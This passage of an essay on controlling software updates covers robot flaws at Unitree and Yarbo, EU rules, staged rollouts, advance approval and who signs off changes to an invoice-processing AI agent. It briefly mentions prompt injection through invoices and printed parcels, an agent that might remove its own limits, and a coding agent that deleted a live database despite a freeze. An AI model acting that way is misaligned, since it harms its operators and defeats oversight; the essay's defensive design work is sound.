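### Unitree's missing fix

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners set up these robots by sending them the home's Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. The firmware used fixed encryption keys for this step, which Makris had already published. Anyone nearby could use the keys to send a command disguised as Wi-Fi details, and the robot would run it with full control of the system. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit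 Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an infected robot could then infect others within Bluetooth range. Makris warned that an attacker could also secretly stop a robot from installing new firmware.

Owners had no fix to approve. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the security research group AHA!, the discoverers first contacted Unitree in May. In July, the company told them a fix might take years. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon release them, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not closed this hole. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and put the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

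Owners also had reason to distrust the connection to Unitree. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that the G1 sent data about its condition to servers in China every 300 seconds, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a companion paper, found that it did so without explicit consent. The Body Problem reports that the data included sound and video, while IEEE Spectrum calls this only a possibility. The service that managed the G1's updates also received commands, so an owner who blocked it to keep Unitree out would also have blocked future fixes.

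Unitree handled the next Bluetooth flaw better. In 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme found that the company's cloud service would give any logged-in customer the secret key to another customer's G1 robot. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Unitree corrected the service within about two months. The correction protected every robot at once, without any owner's approval. Other flaws were in the robot itself and needed new firmware, which Unitree released on 1 September, five days after Laflamme published his findings. Laflamme hadn't tested whether the new firmware worked, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

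Owners may still be waiting for makers to fix many robot flaws. Modern Robotics describes a new public database of such flaws, whose compilers confirmed fixes for only 127 of 255. For flaws in AI software, the share was 90%. Some of the remaining robot flaws may have fixes that the compilers couldn't confirm.

### Yarbo's remote access

In May 2026, Makris disclosed several flaws in Yarbo's mowers, which weigh about 90 kilograms. Every mower contained an undocumented service that allowed logins over the internet. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), owners couldn't switch it off, and it survived factory resets and ordinary firmware updates. The mowers also shared one administrator password.

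*A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes how Makris, who was in Germany, tracked more than 11,000 Yarbo robots and drove one in California onto Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, with its blades switched off. Makris said that even if someone pressed the emergency stop, an attacker could release it with another command.

If the owner of a Yarbo mower chose a new administrator password, the next firmware update changed it back. TechSpot reports that updates also restored remote-access files that owners had removed. An owner who had secured a mower by hand would have been safer without these updates, at least until Yarbo released a real fix.

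Yarbo (2026) acknowledged the day after publication that the core findings were accurate. It temporarily disabled the remote connections, reset the passwords and prepared new firmware. Owners who had taken their mowers offline for safety had to reconnect them briefly to get the fix, though Yarbo promised that staying offline wouldn't affect the warranty. The first round of fixes installed automatically. A later round gave each mower its own login details for Yarbo's cloud, and the company asked owners to install that firmware when prompted.

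Yarbo at first planned to keep remote access for authorised staff. Hollister (2026) reports in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* that the company then promised to install the feature only for owners who ask for it, as a temporary connection for one repair. It also decided to give each mower its own administrator password, but not to share it with owners. This makes it harder for strangers to get in, but also stops owners from logging in to check that Yarbo has kept its promise.

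### The European default

Suppose a family with a four-year-old owns a household robot. Its maker releases a fix for a Bluetooth flaw like Unitree's, then a month later releases a retrained model that changes how the robot picks up and hands over objects when the child is near. The parents have good reason to install the Bluetooth fix immediately, but they may want to wait before accepting the new model.

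The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital parts, makes home update controls possible in principle. Its Annex I requires security updates to install automatically by default where applicable, but owners must be notified and can opt out or temporarily postpone them. Makers must also provide security updates separately from changes in function where technically feasible.

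Under these rules, the Bluetooth fix could install overnight without the parents having to judge it. This suits the finding from user studies that most people can learn little from an update notice. The handling update would arrive separately, so the parents could think about it without leaving the Bluetooth hole open. But the Act doesn't clearly require the maker to ask them before installing it, because the opt-out and the right to postpone apply to security updates. Annex I does require products to protect their programs against changes the user hasn't authorised, but a maker could argue that the owner authorised all its updates by accepting the terms of sale.

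The words "where technically feasible" are also open to dispute. A maker that compiles the wireless software and the robot's model into one file might claim that it can't separate them, even though it chose that design. The rule would protect the family better if regulators judged feasibility when the maker designs the robot, rather than when it releases the update.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. They don't apply to robots placed on the market before then unless the maker substantially modifies them. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in older products, with an early warning within 24 hours. Makris's demonstration wouldn't have triggered this duty by itself, because he had the mower owner's permission and wasn't a malicious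 attacker.

ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices, is older and mostly less strict about updates. It recommends but doesn't require automatic updates that users can enable, disable or postpone. It does require makers to publish how long they will support a device, and it bans passwords that are the same on every device, which would have ruled out Yarbo's. It also recommends that devices keep working locally when they lose their network connection.

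### Charging stations, human authorisation and limits on force

Vermeer and colleagues' RAND paper goes further than either text. One of its proposals would allow a robot to receive software only while it is at rest and connected by cable to an authorised charging station. Its software would then never change during a task, and attackers would find it harder to insert malicious software during an update.

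A robot that charges every night would receive the Bluetooth fix within about a day. Until then, the charging station wouldn't protect it, because an attacker could use the flaw without going through the update process. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest banning wireless reception except from authorised sources. But Unitree's robots already had such a check, and it failed because they treated anyone with the published keys as authorised.

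The charging station would prevent the handling update from taking effect while the robot was passing the child a cup, but the robot would still behave differently the next morning. The station also wouldn't stop a harmful update that the maker had signed. Parents would have a choice if they had to press a button on the station to approve behavioural updates, but that goes beyond the RAND proposal.

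Vermeer and colleagues also propose that AGI should not build or download robot controllers without a person's direct authorisation and supervision, so that an AI system can't reprogram robots by itself. They don't specify who that person should be. The rule might delay an AI-written Bluetooth fix by an hour if one of the maker's engineers can authorise it, but if every owner has to, some robots would remain open to attack for weeks.

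The engineer's authorisation of the handling update would show that a person had agreed to release it, but not that the robot was safe near this child. The rule also applies only to AGI, so a maker that used a more limited AI system to retrain the robot would not have to follow the rule. It is therefore better suited to preventing a takeover by a very capable AI than to checking ordinary updates.

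Limits on speed, movement and force would protect the child better. Vermeer and colleagues suggest them for robots that work close to people, for example to stop a care robot from pinching someone while lifting them. If the robot's motors can't close its hand hard enough to injure a finger, its grip can't injure the child's fingers whichever model is installed. A force limit can't prevent every accident, since the robot can still spill hot soup.

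Such limits need to be in hardware, or at least in a separate controller that ordinary updates can't change. Laflamme warned that an attacker with control of a G1 could disable its collision detection, and Makris could override the Yarbo mower's emergency stop. A software limit would be no safer, since a bad update or an attacker could remove it.

### Letting the owner verify, refuse and disconnect

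The Body Problem argues that owners should be able to verify what software a robot is running, confirm that nobody has altered it remotely without consent, and use the robot without a network. To verify the software, the robot could hash each file and compare the result with the maker's published list. A hacked robot could report a false result, so a separate security chip would have to measure the software as the robot starts. Public release logs could also show whether other households had received the same version.

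With this system, the parents could confirm that the Bluetooth fix was installed. They could also tell that the robot had a new handling model, but not whether that model was safer near the child. An approval right would let them keep the old model while other owners reported problems. They could then install the new one while the child was at nursery and watch the robot use it. A few hours of watching wouldn't reveal rare failures, but it might show that the robot now moved faster or held objects differently.

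Running offline would protect the robot from attacks over the internet, including attacks through remote access like Yarbo's. It wouldn't stop an attacker next door from using the Bluetooth flaw, so the parents would have to turn off Bluetooth too. An offline robot also can't download the fix. The maker could offer the signed file on its website, and the parents could install it from a memory stick without reopening the maker's connection.

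A robot that needs its maker's servers to recognise a chair can't stay offline for long. The Body Problem gives the example of Matic, whose home robots do all their perception, navigation and decision-making on board and keep their maps in the house. This design makes a right to disconnect useful, since the robots keep working without the maker. But it doesn't settle who controls updates, and The Body Problem acknowledges that owners still depend on the maker to some extent when their robots connect to receive one.

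Some owners replace part of the maker's system themselves. Valetudo, a free program for robot vacuums, runs on the vacuum and replaces its connection to the maker's cloud, so the owner can control the vacuum over the home network. The maker's software still drives the vacuum and builds its map, although people sometimes call Valetudo replacement firmware. To install it, an owner needs full access to the vacuum's system, which makers generally withhold. Depending on the model, getting that access can mean opening the case or using a security flaw.

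If a similar program existed for the family's robot, it could stop the maker from changing the handling model remotely. But the Bluetooth fix wouldn't arrive automatically either, so the parents would have to watch for it and install it by hand. A technically skilled owner might accept that work, but it would be a poor default for most homes. A security fix could also close the hole that other owners need to install the program. Makers could avoid this conflict by offering an official way to unlock a robot, for example with a button inside its case.

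### Refusing a fix that protects the neighbours

The parents' right to refuse is strongest when only they bear the consequences. The Bluetooth flaw is different because an infected robot can infect other robots or attack other people. Owning a robot doesn't entitle the family to expose the neighbours to that risk, just as owning a car doesn't entitle someone to drive it with failed brakes.

But the parents could avoid harming others without installing the fix, by switching off the robot's wireless connections and using only its local functions. They have a duty not to leave a dangerous robot connected, and installing the fix is usually the easiest way to meet it. The maker could build this choice into the robot. The owner could postpone the fix for a short time, after which the robot would disconnect itself until the fix was installed. It would still do local tasks such as folding laundry.

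Not everyone has to install a fix to stop a flaw from spreading between robots. Suppose each infected robot would infect three others if none had the fix. If a share v of the robots has it, and infected robots meet the others at random, each infects on average:

3 × (1 − v)

This number falls below one when more than two thirds of the robots have the fix, and an outbreak then tends to die out. An easy opt-out can therefore still leave the public protected, as long as most people keep the default of automatic updates. How many others each infected robot would really infect is unknown, and Laflamme tested the spread of his attack on only two robots in one room. The number would probably be higher in a block of flats than among farmhouses. The calculation also doesn't apply to flaws like Yarbo's, where one attacker could reach every mower directly over the internet.

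Users who leave a security flaw unpatched raise the risk for everyone else, but normally pay nothing for doing so. In *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, August, Dao and Kim (2019) propose that suppliers charge more for software that comes with "patching rights", the ability to choose whether to install security updates, and give a discount to users who accept automatic updates.

Suppose, for example, that installing a fix costs an owner €6 in trouble and risk, while leaving the flaw open would cost the owner €4 on average and the neighbours €10. The owner saves €2 by refusing, but the refusal causes €14 of harm to avoid €6 of cost. If refusing also costs a €10 fee, the owner will install the fix. The same update might cost €20 for another owner, whose robot works with delicate medical equipment. That owner would pay the fee and refuse, which is the better result for everyone together,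 provided the fee compensates the neighbours.

A supplier might not set the fee equal to the harm to the neighbours, since it has its own profit to consider. In a theoretical model of a software market, August and colleagues find that charging for patching rights can improve both security and profits. But it can also leave society worse off when automatic updates cost users little, partly because the supplier's prices deter some people from using the product.

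In homes, a fee would also make refusing easier for wealthy families than for poor ones. Disconnecting an unpatched robot protects the neighbours more directly and gives rich and poor families the same choice. Makers should use either method only for fixes that protect other people. The parents who delay the handling update don't endanger anyone else's robot, so the maker has no comparable reason to charge them or disconnect theirs. If the maker bundles the handling update with the Bluetooth fix, it can't fairly blame the parents for refusing the fix.

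### Undoing a change without reopening a hole

Parents who accept the handling update may want the old behaviour back if the robot starts to hand the child objects too quickly. But robots often block older software, because an attacker who could reinstall it would bring back its known flaws. That block can also keep the parents from undoing the update.

If the robot stores its firmware and its model separately, the maker can set different rules for each. Suppose firmware 8 fixes the Bluetooth flaw in firmware 7, and handling model 5 replaces model 4. The robot should refuse firmware 7 but accept either model with firmware 8.

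| | Model 4, old handling | Model 5, new handling |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware 7, with the Bluetooth flaw | Blocked | Blocked |
| Firmware 8, with the fix | Allowed | Allowed |

The maker would have to pay to test model 4 with firmware 8, and again with each later fix. It could limit the work by supporting only the previous model, perhaps for six months after each behavioural update. That would give the parents time to notice a problem and wait for a corrected version, but not a right to keep the old model forever.

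The separation fails if the old model has the security flaw, for instance if it obeys instructions that a stranger has printed on a parcel. As with the invoice agent's model, retraining it to resist the attack could also change its ordinary behaviour. The parents could instead keep the old model and turn off the risky function, so that the robot wouldn't open parcels but would still hand over cups as before.

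Attackers can also block updates, as Makris warned about Unitree's robots. An infected robot must not be able to stop its owner from installing clean software. The bootloader could accept a signed recovery file from a memory stick, but it should refuse files older than the last important security fix. A factory reset isn't enough by itself, since Yarbo's remote access survived one, and restoring the original software might bring back flaws that the maker has since fixed.

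### When support ends

Eventually the maker stops releasing fixes, and the owner has nothing left to approve or refuse. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to support products for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter. Products that people can reasonably expect to use for more than five years need longer support. At the time of purchase, the maker must state the month and year when support will end. Where feasible, the product must also notify its owner when that date arrives.

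Support can also end early if the maker fails, or pass to a company the robot's owner didn't choose. The Body Problem reports that iRobot, which had sold more than fifty million devices, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and was taken over by Shenzhen Picea Robotics, its main manufacturer and largest creditor. Such a sale can keep updates coming, but it may also give the buyer control of updates to robots already in people's homes. The Body Problem treats iRobot's Chinese ownership as a serious security risk, though it gives no evidence that Picea has misused its access. Owners of connected robots could reasonably expect to be notified before a new company takes control of updates, and to have a chance to disconnect.

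After support ends, any Bluetooth flaw discovered in the family's robot will stay unfixed. The family can keep using the robot with much less risk if it can work offline and has a physical switch for its wireless connections. A robot that depends on a hosted model may stop working when the maker closes its servers. The family robot's handling model will also stop changing, which may please the parents, but they won't get a correction if they discover that it is unsafe around a second child.

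After the maker ends support, someone else could continue to write fixes, but a robot that accepts only updates signed by the maker would reject them. Before support ends, the maker could publish the source code and release a final update that lets owners add the signing key of another supplier or a volunteer group. Attackers might try to add their own keys, so the robot should accept a new key only after somebody presses a button inside its case. That would stop an attack over the internet or Bluetooth, but not one by someone who can enter the house and open the robot.

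## Update controls for organisations

Unlike a family, which usually has one robot, a company may have thousands of devices, so it can try an update on a few of them before the rest install it. Its staff can also write rules for updates in advance, which can take effect when nobody is there to decide, such as at six on a Friday evening.

### Staged rollouts

Suppose a company rolls out an update to 10,000 devices in stages. It updates 100 devices (1%), waits four hours, updates another 1,000 (10%), waits a day, and then updates the remaining 8,900. If the new version crashes every device and someone notices within four hours, 100 devices crash instead of 10,000. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file, so this schedule would have limited that fault to the first group.

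However, the last group keeps the security hole for 28 hours. Altogether, the devices spend about 253,000 hours exposed, compared with 630,000 if they all wait 63 hours for an administrator. But 28 hours is too long for some systems. Attackers reached the Langflow decoys within 20 hours and stole data within 25, when 89% of this company's devices would still have had the old version. For servers that anyone on the internet can reach, the company could cut the waits to one hour and four hours. These shorter waits would still be long enough to reveal an immediate crash, and the last group would be exposed for only five hours.

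Small groups often miss rare faults. The table applies when the company picks the groups at random and the fault appears during the wait.

| Share of devices with the fault | Chance that the first 100 don't show it | Chance that the first 1,100 don't show it | Expected number in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost zero | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 33% | 10 |
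| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 1 |

Faults that a randomly chosen early group doesn't reveal usually affect few devices. The risk is greater when the early group differs from the other devices. In January 2026, a Windows update prevented some computers from shutting down or hibernating. According to Action1's *Microsoft Windows Emergency / Out-of-Band Update Coverage*, this happened only on Windows 11 version 23H2 with two security features switched on, a combination more common on company computers than on home PCs. Microsoft released a fix four days after the monthly update.

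Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 computers had that combination. A random group of 100 would almost certainly have included at least one. But many companies test updates on the IT department's computers. If those all had a newer version of Windows, the fault would have gone unnoticed until the update reached all 500. The first group should therefore include every common configuration, even if that means recruiting people outside the IT department.

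Some faults take longer to appear than any of these waits. An update may break a report that the accounts department runs only at the end of the month, or slowly use up memory until a server fails. A backdoor that stays inactive for two weeks will also pass every stage. And if 40 of the first 100 computers are switched off overnight, only 60 have tested the update, so the company should count devices that report working normally instead of waiting for complaints.

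Microsoft tests Windows updates and then installs them on all its employees' computers at once, rather than in stages. This shortens the time that computers go without an update, but any fault the tests miss reaches everyone. Microsoft employs the engineers who can repair Windows, so its choice is a poor guide for most companies. Kunal Modasiya of the security company Qualys, interviewed in *Patching and preventing issues* (Zorz, 2026), recommends considering how much risk a patch removes and how much damage it could do when choosing between automatic installation, a trial on a few devices and installation everywhere.

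### Microsoft's time limits and updates without a restart

Microsoft used to suggest much longer stages to its customers. In an example from Microsoft's *Manage quality updates*, the IT department gets the update immediately, early adopters get it after two days, and everyone else gets it after seven or nine. Organisations also often allowed themselves 14 or 28 days to patch all their devices, according to *Protect your estate* (AriaUpdated, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog for Windows administrators. Since April 2026, Microsoft has counted a device as current if it installs a security update within three days, exposed if it takes three to seven days, and critical if it takes longer. Devices in the last group of the older example would now be critical before they received the update.

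Administrators use three settings to control when updates are installed. The deferral is how long after its release an update is offered to a device. The deadline limits how long users can then put off installation, and the grace period gives them time before a forced restart. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft is rewriting Windows patch guidance because of AI*, Microsoft recommended in July 2026 a deferral of under three days, a deadline of zero or one day, and a grace period of at most two days. A company following this advice with the longest whole number of days allowed for each setting could still take five days to apply a fix, so some of its devices would count as exposed.

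The restart can account for much of that time. Administrators typically allow three to five days after installation before they force a restart, according to *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Chris_Tulip, 2026). Hotpatching avoids this wait by changing the program while it is running, so the fix takes effect as soon as the device installs it. Microsoft asked four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each about their results, and all four said they had patched 90% of their devices in half the usual time without changing their policies. Microsoft chose the companies and has an interest in the result, but removing a wait of several days should still speed up patching.

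Devices that use hotpatching still need to restart in January, April, July and October, according to Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch is enabling hotpatch updates by default*. A device that moves to a new version of Windows in another month goes back to ordinary updates until the next of these restarts. Hotpatching doesn't make an update safer, but the days it saves can be used for a staged rollout, and a company can still finish sooner than before.

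Microsoft switched hotpatching on by default in May 2026 for eligible devices without their own update policy. Administrators had about six weeks to opt out. One commented under Chris_Tulip's post that this was far too little time for the news to spread. As this change shows, a supplier can alter how updates install as well as what they contain.

### NIST and NCSC guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to "update by default", meaning to apply updates as soon as possible and ideally automatically. According to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*, its 2024 guidance suggested updating internet-facing services within five days, and operating systems and applications within a week. It also reminded organisations to test updates and consider a phased rollout. The NCSC reissued the guidance in May 2026, with "update by default"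 still the first of its five principles. It now also recommends automatic hotpatching where available and automatic updates for embedded devices, SQ Magazine reports.

NIST gives organisations more choice than the British guidance, under which a company needs a reason to delay an update. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) describe patching as preventive maintenance, like servicing a company's vehicles, but treat it as only one way to respond to a vulnerability. An organisation can also accept the risk, share it with an insurer or a hosting company, or avoid it by removing the software. They recognise that an organisation may have to delay a patch to test it, wait for a planned shutdown or train employees. They recommend working out a maintenance plan for each group of systems.

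Souppaya and Scarfone distinguish emergency patching, in which a fix exists and the company installs it faster than usual, from emergency mitigation, in which the company has to protect the system some other way. According to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for 'vulnerability patch wave'*, the NCSC also expects organisations to speed up patching when attackers are using a critical flaw, and to add other safeguards or replace the system when no update is possible. Both approaches require a company to decide beforehand who can declare an emergency and which ordinary steps that person may skip.

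In New Zealand's government manual, GCSB (2025) asks agencies to install critical patches preferably within two days, which is stricter than the NCSC's ordinary schedule. The invoice agent's 63-hour wait would miss that target but meet both Microsoft's three-day limit and the NCSC's five-day one.

### Approving a class of updates in advance

An organisation can update its AI systems faster without giving up human approval if people approve a class of updates instead of each one. They decide which changes belong to the class, which tests an update must pass, and what will stop an update. Every update that meets the conditions then installs automatically.

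The administrator could write the following rule for the invoice agent on an ordinary Tuesday:

1. **Class:** The rule covers security fixes to the agent program that arrive through the supplier's usual publishing route. They mustn't add packages, ask for new permissions or change the standing instructions.
2. **Tests:** On a copy of the server, the new version must process 300 archived invoices with no more mistakes than the old one. It mustn't contact any new addresses or raise costs by more than 10%.
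3. **Stopping conditions:** If the program crashes or proposes unusual payments within four hours of installation, the updater restores the old version. Because that reopens the hole, the updater also stops the agent from reading new attachments and alerts the administrator.
4. **Expiry:** The rule ends after six months unless she renews it.

With this rule, the fix released on Friday at six could be running by eight. A malicious release could still pass if it showed no malicious behaviour during the tests. But the rule would have rejected the malicious axios versions, which added a new package and bypassed the usual publishing route. An update that fails a condition waits for a person to review it, so the administrator sees fewer requests, each with a stated reason for concern.

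Microsoft already offers a simple form of advance approval. Since autumn 2026, administrators have been able to choose automatic or manual approval separately for monthly security updates, emergency security updates and two kinds of non-security update, according to Microsoft's *More control for Windows Autopatch updates*. These settings sort updates by Microsoft's label rather than by what they change, so if monthly security updates are set to automatic, one that also alters how scripts run would install without review.

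*Update and Change Control*, a community guide to running a software agent, rejects advance approval. Under its rules, each approval covers one update and then expires, and an unanswered request counts as a refusal. The guide defends this friction as a way to make someone consciously evaluate every change. But asking for approval doesn't ensure careful evaluation, as Anthropic's permission-prompt trial showed, and DORA found no sign that outside approval made changes fail less often. If the administrator never answered the request, the security hole would stay open indefinitely. Other parts of the guide fit well into an advance approval, especially its rules that updates may come only from fixed sources and may never give the agent new permissions.

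### Advance approval for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a form of advance approval for AI models in medical devices. Traditionally, a manufacturer had to make a new submission to change an approved model. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes a limited set of future changes in its original submission. Once the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

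Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, show how rarely manufacturers updated models before these plans became established. They traced 416 AI devices through FDA approvals up to July 2023. Manufacturers had reported updates to 101 of them, but retraining on new data for only six. Manufacturers had added functions much more often, such as detecting fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. The approval rules probably contributed to this, but new data and computing also cost money, and new functions help to sell a device. The documents didn't explain changes to the models in another 22 devices, so more models may have been retrained.

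To test the effect of retraining, the researchers also trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from three American hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from another of the hospitals. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Retraining raised AUC at the new hospital by 0.075 on average but lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176.

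A model from the National Institutes of Health scored 0.645 on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Retraining on the Boston data raised that score to 0.883, but lowered the model's score on X-rays from its original hospital from 0.835 to 0.691. A plan that required testing only in Boston would have allowed this update, and patients at the original hospital would have received a worse model. A better plan would require the new version to perform at least as well as the old one at every hospital that receives it, or would allow each hospital to have its own version.

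The invoice agent needs the same protection. If the supplier retrains a model to read German invoices better, the company should check that the model still reads French ones correctly. The FDA can demand the manufacturer's evidence before the device goes on sale, but a small customer usually has to rely on its own tests and whatever the supplier publishes.

### When automatic installation is justified

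Advance approval still requires someone to decide which updates belong in the automatic class. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes criteria for security work done by AI, including installing patches. He favours automatic action when people can undo it, an independent check exists, time is too short for a proper review, reviewers would otherwise face too many decisions, and delay would help attackers. The table applies these conditions to two updates for the invoice agent.

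| Condition | Fix for a flaw in file handling | New model version |
|---|---|---|
| The company can undo the change | Yes, but rollback reopens the hole | It can switch back until the old version retires, but may not recover wrong payments |
| An independent check exists | Yes, automated tests and archived invoices | Partly; the archive tests payments but not unfamiliar behaviour |
| There is too little time to review | Yes, if attackers can reach the agent | Usually not; suppliers often give months of notice |
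| Reviewers face too many decisions | Increasingly, as suppliers release more fixes | No; there are only a few versions a year |
| Delay helps attackers | Yes | Only if the new version closes a weakness |

The security fix largely meets the conditions, but the new model version mostly does not. Ghanem would allow a patch to install automatically if it has passed fixed tests, goes to a small group first and can roll back automatically. However, Ghanem says people should always decide whether to replace a model, disable a safeguard or change the limits on what a system may do by itself.

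The check also has to be independent of the system it checks, which a second AI model may not be. Suppose the agent makes mistakes on 2% of the company's 5,000 monthly invoices, and another model checks its work. In a trial, the checker misses 10% of mistakes that staff have planted, so the company might expect ten wrong invoices to go unnoticed each month. But if both models were trained on similar data, they may fail on the same invoices. If the checker misses 30% of the agent's own mistakes, 30 wrong invoices get through each month. Ghanem calls the ratio of the second miss rate to the first, here three, the coincident-failure ratio, and advises measuring it again whenever either model changes.

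Ghanem's article is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. He presents some of its central claims as hypotheses, including that when there are many automatic actions, checking a sample of them catches more errors than approving each one. The results of Anthropic's trial are consistent with this, but the trial didn't compare approval with sampling.

His rule on models is also stricter than the FDA's, since a change control plan can allow a manufacturer to retrain a model within limits the FDA has already approved. The FDA's approach works best for a model with one narrow task and a known right answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Paying invoices is close to that kind of task, but the invoice agent also writes emails and uses other tools, so a test of payments covers only part of what a new model might change. The company should have a person approve each new model,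 at least until it has compared several versions and knows which tests predict problems.

### Who approves changes to the agent

The accounts department has to deal with any wrong payments, and its head knows which mistakes the company can tolerate, so he should decide whether to switch models after the administrator has compared the old and new ones. He should also approve the standing instructions, which determine how the agent pays the company's bills. The administrator can approve a new tool if the person responsible for the data it would receive agrees.

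New permissions need separate approval even if they arrive in the same package as a security fix. The updater should install the new program with the old permissions, and any function that needs additional permissions should stay off until someone approves them.

The agent shouldn't approve any of these changes itself. A malicious invoice could contain hidden instructions to accept an update, and a model with a blind spot may overlook the same problem in its replacement. An agent that controlled its own updates could also remove the limits people had set for it. It can still look for new versions, summarise release notes and run tests.

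Telling the agent not to update itself isn't enough. Ghanem describes a publicised trial in 2025 in which a coding agent deleted a live database although people had told it that all changes were frozen. The supplier responded by separating test data from live data and improving rollback. Similarly, the invoice agent should run under an account that can't change its program files, instructions or permissions. A separate updater should make those changes, following the rule that people approved. This keeps updates automatic without letting the agent decide how it is updated.

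Two people should sign when a change gives the agent a power whose misuse the company can't undo. Examples include a higher payment limit, access to a new bank account and permission to contact any address on the internet. Two people should also sign any change that disables a safeguard or widens the advance approval rule, since it could let many later updates through. One person should be enough to reduce the agent's powers, because doing so by mistake usually causes only a delay.

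A second signature helps only if the two people judge the update separately. They should use different devices and accounts, because the attacker in LiteLLM's October incident approved a release from a second stolen account. Each should also record a decision before seeing the other's. An urgent security fix shouldn't need two signatures, because it would have to wait whenever either person was away.

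### Protection while a fix waits

Some fixes will still have to wait because they fail a test, need a restart at a bad time or don't exist yet. In the meantime, a company can protect itself by making the flaw harder to reach or less useful to an attacker. The options Souppaya and Scarfone list include disabling the vulnerable feature, isolating the system with firewalls and uninstalling the software. They note that only a patch or a newer version can remove a vulnerability completely without removing functions.

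Isolation works well when attackers have to connect to the system directly. If the flaw is in the agent's web interface, the company can block outside connections and keep processing invoices. It can also divide its network so that an attacker who takes over the agent can't reach the payroll server. Microsoft (2026) recommends dividing networks this way, and considers detecting and containing attacks to be as important now as patching quickly.

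A firewall is much less useful if the attack arrives in an invoice, because the agent has to read invoices to do its job. The company can instead reduce the agent's permissions, so that it still reads invoices and prepares payments but a person has to send them. If the flaw allows an attacker to take over the whole program, even reading invoices is dangerous, so the company should turn off attachments or stop the agent. At 5,000 invoices a month, about 440 would be waiting after 63 hours, and probably fewer over a weekend. The backlog would be inconvenient, but staff could clear it within a few days.

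These measures can take effect automatically even when the fix can't. The administrator could set a rule in advance that turns off attachments when notice of a critical flaw arrives, until the fix is installed or she overrides the rule. Ghanem would allow such automatic isolation if the company can restore the system automatically and has tested that it works. Laptops can have a similar rule. Microsoft recommends denying access to company resources to devices that lack required updates, so someone who postpones an update loses access instead of putting everyone else at risk.

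Temporary protection can become a reason never to install the fix. Each temporary measure should therefore have an end date and a named person who must install the fix by then or explain the delay.

### Controls by type of update

The following table combines the guidance, incidents and calculations discussed so far and applies them to a company with an invoice agent and a fleet of ordinary computers. No agency or supplier has issued it, and the delays are judgements that a company should adjust to its own risks. Each delay starts at the supplier's release unless the entry gives another starting point.

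| Type of update | Control | Maximum delay | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix for a flaw that attackers are using or can easily reach over the internet | Automatic installation after short tests; isolation or reduced permissions until then | 24 hours, with protection in place within the first few | Administrator, through a rule approved in advance |
| Other security fix | Staged rollout that stops automatically if devices fail | 3 days for most devices; 7 days for systems that are hard to reach | Administrator |
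| Known flaw with no usable fix | Disable the feature, isolate the system or stop the agent | A few hours after the warning | Administrator on call |
| Feature change or package update without a security fix | Seven-day cooldown, then tests and a staged rollout | 30 days | Administrator |
| New model version | Pin the old version; compare both on archived invoices | One month before the old version retires | Head of accounts, using the administrator's tests |
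| Model retrained to close a security weakness | Have a person send payments immediately; run a shorter comparison | 7 days | Head of accounts |
| Standing instructions | Show the changed sentences; test them on archived invoices | 7 days; the same day if the current text is causing harm | Head of accounts |
| New tool, or a tool that requests new data | Block the new tool or data until someone approves it | None; the old limits stay until then | Administrator and the person responsible for the data |
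| Wider permissions or a weaker safeguard | Two separate signatures | None; the old limits stay until both people agree | Head of accounts and administrator |
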